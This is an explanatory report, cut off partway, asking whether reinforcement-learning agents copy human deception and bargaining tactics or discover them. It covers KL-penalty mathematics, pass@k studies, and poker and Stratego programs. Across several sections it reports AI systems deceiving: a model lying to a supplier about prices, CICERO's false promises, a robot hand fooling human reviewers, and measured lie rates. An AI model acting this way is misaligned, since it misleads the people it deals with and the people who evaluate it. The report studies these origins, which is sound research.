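# Do reinforcement-learning agents reuse human deception, persuasion and negotiation tactics, or discover their own?

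## The question, the agents and the tactics

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used it to build agents that play poker and strategy games, haggle over prices and try to change people's minds, and many of these agents deceive. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collects more than a dozen cases of deception by AI systems. A poker program bet heavily on a hand that was not the best at the table and scared its opponents into folding. A program playing the war game *StarCraft II* sent troops to an area purely as a distraction. People use these tactics too, and most agents that use language began as models of human writing, so it is unclear whether the agents learned their tactics from people or discovered them independently.

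In an invented example, an agent is buying a second-hand bicycle for its owner, and the seller wants $200. The agent replies that a shop across town has the same model for $150, but that it would rather buy from this seller if they can come close to that price. The shop does not exist. The seller settles for $160.

A buying agent that invents a better offer at another shop may be repeating a line from human writing, where buyers often mention such offers. But an agent rewarded for low prices could also discover the line by trying enough different sentences, and the reward would then reinforce it.

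Current systems do much the same thing. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The model had asked the first supplier for the $1.00 price and been refused. The second supplier matched it. Andon Labs was testing a finished model, though, so the episode doesn't show which part of the training produced the tactic.

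### The stages of training

The first stage is training on human records. A language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, while a game-playing program can learn to predict the next move in recorded human games. The model isn't yet trained to win or persuade, but it still learns how people haggle, because sellers' excuses and buyers' threats are part of what it has to predict. A model's repertoire is the set of tactics it produces with noticeable frequency before RL starts. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) supports this picture for reasoning problems, identifying five strategies that examples or instructions could reliably elicit from a pretrained model. Bargaining tactics may be harder to separate into distinct strategies.

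Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and trains the model to imitate example dialogues or games. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write its objective as maximising

Σ log π(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the example response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response. A response outside the examples earns no credit, however well it would have worked. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a tactic directly only if somebody demonstrated it, though it may also bring forward one that the model already had. The model as it stands at the end of this, just before RL, is the starting model.

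RL changes the objective to

Σ E[R(x, y)]

where the model itself now generates y, R is the score, and E stands for the average over the model's attempts. In practice the model makes several complete attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the better ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, explains why this can go further than imitation: the model may stumble on a strategy that appears in no demonstration, and if the strategy scores well, training reinforces it. Yet in the measurements that the same account gives, this potential went mostly unused. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had become better at picking its best path and had gained no new ones that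 the measurement could pick up.

RL can only reward what the model does during training, so if the starting model never mentions a rival offer, RL can't reinforce that tactic. If it mentions a rival offer in one of every thousand negotiations, ten thousand practice negotiations will contain about ten examples, which may be enough for the tactic to become more common. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which penalizes the trained model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. This keeps the agent's behavior closer to what it was before training.

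In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or another trained agent, usually still with RL. A fixed seller that believes a buyer's made-up offer from another shop will believe it every time, but a seller that is also learning will eventually stop believing it, and the buyer will then need a better lie or a different tactic. Self-play can also start from random behaviour, without human records, which makes it about the cleanest test available of whether agents discover tactics on their own.

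### The tactics

A tactic is a recognisable move meant to change another party's belief or choice. Seven tactics cover most of what bargaining and persuading agents do, though catalogues can be much longer. *AVCORP* (2026) lists 37 deceptive tactics, from half-truths to bold falsehoods.

| Tactic | Definition | In the bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Acting or speaking as though one's position were stronger than it is | The agent breaks off the talks with nowhere else to buy |
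| Feigned interest | Asking for something one does not value in order to "concede" it later | It insists on a free lock, then drops the lock in return for $10 off |
| Anchoring | Opening with an extreme offer so that the final price lands closer to it | It opens at $60 |
| False promise | Committing to a future act that one has no plan to carry out | It promises to send the seller more customers |
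| Fabrication | Stating a supporting fact that the available evidence does not contain | The shop across town |
| Flattery | Praise or agreement that serves to win favour | It admires how well the seller has kept the bicycle |
| Pressure | Raising the cost, or the apparent cost, of refusing or waiting | It says that the offer ends in ten minutes |

These tactics overlap. The shop across town is a fabrication that also serves as a bluff. Anchoring need not involve a false statement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best-performing sellers opened far above cost and then conceded in measured steps over several rounds, which left them room to find out how much each buyer would pay. That limit is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still make the deal. A negotiation agent from 2017 became famous for feigning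 interest, and the best-known false promises came from CICERO, Meta's system for the board game *Diplomacy*.

It is uncertain how much the false statements help. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had language models try to sway other models by persuasion, deception and coercion, and found false assertions in 77% of the deception transcripts. Transcripts with a false claim ended in approval 43% of the time, against 27% for those without. But the rates were 48% and 16% in one setting and 48% and 44% in another, so whether lying helps, and therefore whether RL would reward it, depends a good deal on the environment.

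### Lying, misleading and withholding

Lying is narrower than deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. The agent's claim about the shop across town fits this definition if the agent has beliefs and intentions. If the agent had instead said truthfully that it had seen this model for $150, but left out that the advertisement was three years old, it would have been misleading without lying, which philosophers call paltering. If the owner needs a bicycle by tomorrow and the agent doesn't mention it, the agent is withholding information, and under the traditional definition nobody can lie by omission. But people can deceive by staying silent, or by actions such as packing a bag to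 make a thief think the house will be empty.

Philosophers disagree about whether false statements in bargaining are lies, even when people make them. Thomas Carson argues that when two cynical negotiators each know that the other routinely misstates his limits, "that is the highest I can go" carries no guarantee of truth and so is not a lie. Roy Sorensen would count a negotiator's falsehood as a bald-faced lie. Carson's argument seems harder to apply to a buyer's claim about an invented shop, since the seller has more reason to take that claim as fact.

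The traditional definition also fits machines badly. It requires a speaker with beliefs and an addressee whom the speaker takes to be a person, so on a strict reading two bargaining programs cannot lie to each other. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by defining deception functionally. Park and colleagues say a system deceives when it regularly causes false beliefs in others to achieve some result other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, and they state that this does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), similarly looks at whether a signal leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system. The rest of this report uses "deception" in this functional sense.

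A functional definition of deception must still distinguish it from error, and the studies do this differently. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. *The Point of No Return* (2026) derives the label from the game itself, for instance from a player's hidden cards and next move, rather than from human judgement of the dialogue. *PieArena* (2026) has other language models judge the transcripts, with human annotations as a check, and reports lie rates in realistic negotiations from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, one model acknowledged 18% of its false claims when asked, and another acknowledged all of them. Numbers from different studies are therefore hard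 to compare, and it is safer to compare models, or stages of training, under a single test.

### Four possible origins

The simplest possibility is that the agent copied the tactic word for word from human text. Language models repeat claims that are common in human text, such as that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, and they could pick up a stock phrase like "I have a better offer elsewhere" in the same way.

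A tactic can also be a rare habit that RL amplified. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that when a model played the buyer, 3% of its opening bids were anchors below its target price before RL, and 78% were afterwards. Experiments with mathematics show the mechanism more clearly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. After RL, the models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards) on harder puzzles. Those that knew both reached at least 95%, because they had learned to use the method that suited each puzzle. The researchers saw no new method appear. RL does not always amplify the best option. In one run in *Echo Chamber* (2025), a model moved almost entirely to one of the styles in its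 pretraining data while its accuracy fell.

A third route is recombination, in which an agent combines old parts into something new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol-replacement rules, so that they could check every step against the grammar. The task was to shrink a long string to a single symbol, and on the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model was allowed. During RL the model began to fuse rules. For example, it combined the rules that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a" to turn "bae" straight into "a". Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it could solve such problems reliably with 16 attempts. A bargaining agent might similarly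 combine a made-up price with a made-up deadline without ever having seen the two together.

Last, an agent may discover a tactic without a human example to copy. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when human reviewers, watching through a camera, approved of how it grasped a ball. Without being shown how, it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked like it was grasping the ball.

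For an agent that began with human text, this last origin is very hard to prove. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that when a new behaviour appears after RL, it is usually unclear whether the starting model lacked it or produced it only rarely. Even a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3% per attempt, and RL can involve far more than 1,024 attempts.

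### Wording and function

A tactic has a wording and a strategic function, and the two can have different origins. When a buyer tells a seller about a shop across town, the function of that sentence is to make the seller believe that the buyer can walk away. An agent could serve the same function with different words, or in a game without words.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives a good example of an agent whose wording did not reveal its strategy. A fine-tuned model selling salt said it was "happy to offer a fair price" and proposed a mutually agreeable deal, then asked for $7.00. Its language stayed bland throughout, with no aggressive phrases, while its offers pushed past the buyer's reservation price. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found something similar when language models played *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid being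 voted out. Deception mostly accompanied directives, the ordinary task-oriented talk of the game, and seldom open denial or self-justification. Such polite or businesslike wording could easily come from human text even where the reward had shaped how the agent used it, so familiar wording is weak evidence that the strategy behind it is also borrowed.

### Why the origin matters

If a model already knows human tactics before it is trained in a simulated market, a reward for low prices will also strengthen any invented rival offer that the model happens to try and that works. The developer may well miss this, because the market's rules don't mention lying, and has to look at what the model was doing before RL to find it. If agents would find the same tactics without human data, removing deceit from that data won't help much, and the reward itself has to change.

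Researchers take three broad views. The reuse view is that RL mainly selects and amplifies tactics the model already learned from human data. The discovery view is that agents find tactics because those tactics earn reward in the game, and would find them without human data. The mixed view is that human data supply the language and the tactics, while reward determines which tactics the agent uses, when, and how aggressively.

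## The case that reinforcement learning reuses human tactics

The reuse view starts from the fact that RL can reward only what a model does during training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) write in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that RL "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, conclude that the abilities of the RL-trained models they tested came from, and were limited by, the starting models. Both papers are about mathematics and similar tasks. The version that covers bluffs and invented offers is a reconstruction from their results and two mathematical arguments, one about the KL penalty and one about sampling.

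### What a KL penalty permits

With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a complete output, such as everything the buyer says in a negotiation, and r(x) is its score. The starting model is π₀ and the model in training is π. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as π puts more probability on outputs that π₀ rarely produces. The number β sets how heavily training penalises π for moving away from π₀.

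Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Both parts of J are averages over the outputs of π, so they combine into the average of r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)). Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x) = β log Z + β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)), and substituting this for r(x) leaves

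J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for sequences of several steps, which resemble a negotiation more than a single message does.

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's negotiations contain an invented rival offer, that those negotiations all score 0.5 more than the others, and that β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of the tactic by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds were 1 to 99 and become about 1.5 to 1, so the tactic now appears in about 60% of negotiations. The same reward does much less for a tactic that starts out rarer:

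| Share before RL | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% |
| 0 | 0 |

A stronger penalty shrinks all of these changes. With β at 0.5, the tactic that began at 1% would reach only 2.7%.

The formula also implies that if two outputs earn the same reward, training preserves the ratio between their probabilities. A model that attributed its invented offer to "another shop" nine times as often as to "my neighbour" would keep doing so, as long as sellers responded equally well to both. The reward would change how often the model lies but not how it words the lie, roughly as the reuse view predicts. Some *Diplomacy* agents plan with a similar penalty for straying from human play.

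Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. But the formula describes an optimum that training may not reach, and it depends on the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Some developers leave the penalty out. The reuse view then needs a different argument because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum without a penalty puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring output, however rare that output was at the start.

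### A tactic has to be tried

That argument is about sampling: a tactic that never comes up never earns a reward. If a tactic appears in a share p of negotiations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n negotiations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Before RL, the buyer that Hua and colleagues trained opened with an anchor in 3% of negotiations. At that rate, the chance of at least one anchor in 144 practice negotiations is 98.8%. If a tactic appears only once in 100,000 negotiations, the chance is 0.14%, and it would take about 69,000 negotiations to raise it to 50%. Such rarity would explain results like SocialRL's failure to learn anchoring without demonstrations.

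Seeing a tactic once is rarely enough, though. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how much exposure is enough, using a custom puzzle world. A key usually opens a locked chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work, but the player sees the same message, "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million simulated games, to control exactly how often the models saw a player make that switch. Then they applied RL without a KL penalty.

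When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, RL with small groups of attempts taught it in 9 of 10 runs. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, RL taught it in none of 90 runs. In those runs, RL cut the switch's already low probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept winning and RL kept rewarding it.

The researchers' training method, like much current RL for language models, compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts at it, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The researchers could therefore predict which runs would succeed by calculating, before training, how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, about a one in ten chance with 10, and a nine in ten chance with 80. They also predicted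 from this count that more practice would help, and it did. With four to eight times the training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

If the threshold of 35 successes also held for bargaining, and 1 in every 1,000 attempts produced a successful bluff, an agent training in groups of eight would need about 35,000 negotiations for an even chance of learning to bluff. This is only a rough estimate, because the threshold is specific to the puzzle world. But 35,000 is a plausible number of negotiations to simulate, so a tactic that looks absent in a small experiment could well appear in a large one.

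### Evidence from mathematics

Researchers have tested the reuse view most closely on mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a model can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained model should lead at one attempt, and the starting model should catch up as k grows if RL only makes good solutions more frequent, but not if RL adds new ones.

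Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up and then overtook the trained ones, across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On a benchmark called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. They could also watch the gap open during a single run, on the very problems that the model was practising:

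| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On a set of 30 competition problems from 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

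A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The researchers also found that the trained model's solutions were ones the starting model was already likely to write, but they checked this on only two problems.

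These findings don't depend on a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues used none when they compared six RL algorithms, and adding a small one to a further run made the trained model's pass@128 much lower. The pattern did not fully hold on MATH500, an easier benchmark. All six algorithms at first left the model slightly ahead at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2% for the starting model), and one of them fell behind only with longer training. Distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, did raise a model's results at every k. The model gained new methods from examples, as the reuse view would predict.

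Gandhi and colleagues varied the starting model instead. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, identical RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both began at a similar, low level, but training raised Qwen to about 60% accuracy and Llama to about 30%. Before RL, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

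That alone would only show a correlation, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed these habits. After the same RL, it matched Qwen. It did just as well when the examples showed the habits but all ended in wrong answers, while examples padded with meaningless filler did not help. When the examples taught four habits at once, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened working backwards from the target and setting intermediate goals.

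If bargaining works the same way, a model that has read many negotiations where people bluff badly could still learn to bluff well, because it would already have the habit of bluffing and training would reward the bluffs that worked. Gandhi and colleagues expect their principle to extend to other domains, but they tested it only on Countdown.

Later studies mostly agree that short RL training runs draw on abilities the starting model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The starting model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL and found that they lost correct solutions to more questions than they gained. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a starting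 model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves within k attempts, predicts its pass@k after RL.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that the trained model and its starting model ranked a different next word first at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and the starting model's everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Exaggerating the starting model's existing preferences did not consistently reproduce the gain on competition problems. RL therefore changed very little of the text, but it did more than make the model's favourite answers more frequent. The equivalent in bargaining might be a buyer who talks exactly as before but names a different opening price.

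### The replies

One reply is that these studies stopped training too early. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL can solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues make this easy to believe, because a switch that looked unlearnable only needed a larger budget. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise concludes that sustained training can add modest new reasoning ability, though its short runs mostly brought out ability the model already had. Yue and colleagues, however, saw the number of solvable problems fall as training went on. Longer training evidently isn't enough on its own, and the choice of problems and the room left for exploration probably matter too.

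The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL applied directly to a partly trained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. The first result may not contradict Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly in their mathematics experiments. Their starting models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so 32 attempts may be too few to show the same pattern.

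A deeper reply comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models learn new skills during RL by composing old ones. For example, a model that can already compute f and g separately learns to compute one inside the other. This ability carried over to a different task on which the model had never practised composition, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. Yuan and colleagues report that next-word training on the same data produced neither effect, which counts against the view that RL merely does more efficiently what imitation does.

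Other experiments on composition give different results on how much help the model needs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a model on problems that chained two calculations together, and RL then extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without the two-calculation examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. They acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL to be good at two separate skills almost always failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora had more success with Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), where RL generalised to longer puzzles and to arrangements of steps not seen in training.

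Differences in what the models practised seem to explain some of the disagreement. *OMEGA* trained the skills separately and tested them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combination. Negotiation combines skills from the first round, so an agent that practises whole negotiations is better placed to learn combinations, as long as some early combination succeeds.

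According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), how likely the starting model is to produce a response strongly affects how easily RL can teach it, but a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. A dense reward gives feedback along the way instead of only at the end, so the model gets credit for each small improvement and doesn't have to stumble on the finished behaviour.

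### How rare is absent?

The main objection to the reuse view is that "already present" has no clear meaning for a language model. The model gives some probability to every possible next word, and so to every string, including strings that no human ever wrote. The bottom row of the table above, where a tactic with zero probability stays at zero, never strictly applies unless the developer cuts off unlikely words during sampling. Taken literally, the claim that RL only amplifies what was already there is therefore true of any result.

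Yue and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even picking words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Their claim is about realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts. This makes the claim testable, but the line between old and new then depends on how many attempts researchers choose to sample.

With a KL penalty, a defender of the reuse view can draw the line between reused and new tactics in a less arbitrary place. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, RL can multiply the odds of a tactic by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. A tactic that starts at one in a billion can then reach only about one in 45,000, which is out of reach for practical purposes. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of reachability as its test. In its account, RL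 under a strong penalty reweights behaviour that was already accessible, and training counts as creating a capability only when it makes new behaviour reachable. But with β at 0.001, the value that Yue and colleagues used when they tried a penalty, the same calculation gives a factor of exp(1,000), which is too large to rule out any tactic in practice. The defender then has only the sampling argument, whose limit depends on the sampling budget.

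Long sequences of moves are harder to explain as reuse. Suppose a swindle takes ten moves, and the starting model would make each one, given the moves before it, one time in ten. The model would complete the whole swindle one time in ten billion, which is practically never. If RL produces an agent that completes it regularly, the individual moves came from human data, but it would be strange to say that the agent learned the swindle from people.

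Abdulsalam and colleagues show how RL can reach such sequences. In their symbol-rewriting task, the model earned a reward only for the right final symbol, but 60% of its training problems were short enough to solve with the basic rules one at a time. RL strengthened those rules first. The fused rules began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and overtook the basic ones at around 12,500. The researchers then repeated the central test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of the shortcuts also worked on a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

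An agent may learn a tactic that never appears in training if a similar one does. In one of the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned from the other obstacles a general habit of switching tools after a failure. A bargaining agent rewarded for inventing rival offers might similarly begin to invent deadlines. Defenders of the reuse view could still argue that the general habit came from human data, but they could no longer predict the agent's tactics by listing the ones the starting model used.

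### From mathematics to bargaining

The formula and the sampling argument don't depend on the task, so they hold for bargaining as well as mathematics. The experimental results carry over less well, and only some of the differences between the two tasks weaken the case for reuse, while others strengthen it.

A competition problem may need a long chain of correct steps, whereas inventing a rival offer takes a single sentence, and human writing is full of haggling. A starting model that can solve a hard problem once in a few hundred attempts can probably produce most familiar bargaining tactics much more often than that. It would be surprising if RL had to discover short tactics like bluffing, flattery and false deadlines rather than reuse them.

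Prices, on the other hand, make a dense reward. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but a buyer who pays $170 does slightly better than one who pays $175. An agent can lower its opening offer by a few dollars at a time, earning slightly more with each change, until it anchors at a price the starting model would almost never have tried. It can't learn to mention an invented shop this gradually, because a buyer either mentions one or doesn't. RL might therefore find extreme offers without human examples but still depend on human text for its lies.

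Bargaining also takes several turns, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that multi-turn interaction might let RL go beyond the starting model. They contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch. They argue that language has far more possible actions than Go, so a language model needs pretraining to get any reward at all, but that this pretraining then keeps the model close to what it could already do.

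Recent work on agents that search and use software tools supports their suggestion about multi-turn training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction, and found that RL extended what agents could solve on tasks that combined several uses of a tool. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL-trained search agents answered prompts that the starting model had never solved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds an expansion, but it can shrink or reverse when the agent has fewer rounds. The gains came mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, while the individual steps were not consistently better. A negotiator trained this way might use the same sentences as before but be much better at deciding when to concede, or at changing course after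 a refusal.

Pass@k needs adapting for negotiation. In mathematics, one correct solution in 256 attempts shows that the model can solve the problem. One low price in 256 negotiations might only show that the seller was generous that time, and two agents can reach the same price by different tactics. A comparable test would run the starting model several hundred times against the same opponent and count the bluffs and false claims in the transcripts as well as the deals.

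## The case that agents discover the tactics from the game itself

The argument for discovery is that in some games a player who never deceives loses to one who does, so any learner that gets good enough will end up deceiving, whatever data it began with. A program that bluffs like a person needn't have learned to do so from people, because both face the same payoffs and may have found the same tactic separately. Poker is a good test of this because mathematicians worked out how often a player should bluff long before programs could beat professionals.

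### How often to bluff

Suppose that the pot holds P and one player bets a further B. The bettor has either a hand that is sure to win or a worthless one. The other player, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. A caller who catches a bluff wins the pot and the bet, P + B, and one who runs into the strong hand loses B. If a share q of bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

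q(P + B) − (1 − q)B

Folding earns nothing, so the caller is indifferent between the two when this average is zero, at

q = B / (P + 2B)

If bluffs are rarer than this, the caller should always fold, and the bettor can profit by bluffing more. If they are more common, the caller should always call, and bluffs lose money. When the caller calls a share P/(P + B) of bets, the bettor is also indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, because a bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses B otherwise. These two rates form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* derives the same rates for a bet of one unit.

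| Size of the bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets that the caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The whole pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |
| Ten times the pot | 48% | 9% |

The mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), found the same ratio in a complete game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player either bets another chip or passes. The second can call or fold after a bet, and can bet or pass after a pass. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, the formula predicts that a quarter of bets will be bluffs.

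In Kuhn's solution, after the first player passes, the second player always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 a third of the time. To an opponent holding the 2, the 1 and the 3 are equally likely, so a quarter of the bets that opponent faces are bluffs. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which tests a modern poker agent against Kuhn's solution, lists the first player's optimal strategies as betting the 1 with probability α and the 3 with probability 3α, for any α from 0 to 1/3. A quarter of these bets are again bluffs whenever α is above 0. When α is 0, the first player never bluffs but always passes with the 3, concealing a strong hand, which Kuhn calls underbidding. Every optimal strategy for either player therefore involves bluffing or underbidding.

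When both sides play this game optimally, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffs by betting the 1, Kuhn's payoff table implies that their best possible result is an average loss of 1/18, because the first player can safely fold the 2 whenever the second player bets.

Kuhn also varied the stakes. With an ante of a and a bet of b, the second player bluffs with the 1 at a rate of b/(2a + b), which rises as the bet grows. Bluffing stops once the bet is as large as the pot. The opponent holds the 3 half the time and always calls with it, so a bluff can succeed at most half the time, which isn't enough to make a profit at that size. In full-size poker, much larger bluffs can be profitable because an opponent seldom holds a hand that is certain to win. In both games the bluffing rate depends only on the rules and the stakes.

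A program can learn to bluff without knowing this mathematics. Suppose it starts by playing Kuhn's game at random against an opponent that does the same. Passing with the 1 after a pass ends the hand and always loses one chip. Betting wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls, so it loses half a chip on average. RL will therefore favour the bluff from the start. As bluffs become common, the opponent earns more by calling with the 2, so bluffs fail more often and the program bluffs less.

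The sampling problem that supports the reuse view hardly arises in poker, because a bet is already one of the available moves, whereas a bargaining agent has to compose a sentence. A player choosing at random bets half the time when it holds the 1, so it tries the bluff often.

### Poker programs

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat champion players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It learned mainly through counterfactual regret minimisation, a close relative of RL. The program plays against itself, works out how much better each alternative would have done at every decision, and shifts towards those that would have improved its results most. When two such learners play each other, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement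 Learning*. A poker program that approaches this equilibrium learns to bluff.

Libratus surprised its opponents with aggressive overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), these were not part of top-level play at the time. By the formula above, a player who bets twice the pot should be bluffing 40% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* takes cases like this as evidence that RL does more than reproduce known play efficiently. Human poker players had always bluffed, though, so Libratus extended a known tactic to larger bets.

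Pluribus, the same researchers' program for six players, followed in 2019 and also learned by playing against copies of itself. Park and colleagues' collection includes it as the poker program that bluffs. Brown and Sandholm reported that it only called in one betting round and then opened the next with a bet far more often than professionals do. Traditional advice treats this play as a mistake.

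Ganzfried (2021) points out in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* that Libratus learned to play hands in which each player starts with 200 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, and Pluribus learned with 100 times. A different starting amount requires a new calculation. This fits the discovery view, in which the right amount of bluffing depends on the particular game.

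### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and then the higher rank wins. The exception is the low-ranked Spy, which can capture the 10, the strongest piece, if it attacks first. A player can therefore bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were strong, or a strong piece as if it were weak.

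DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, learned entirely from self-play, without any human games. Its training penalized departures from a reference strategy, much like the KL penalty on language models. But the reference began as random play, and the method kept replacing it with the strategy DeepNash had just learned, so the penalty never kept DeepNash close to human play.

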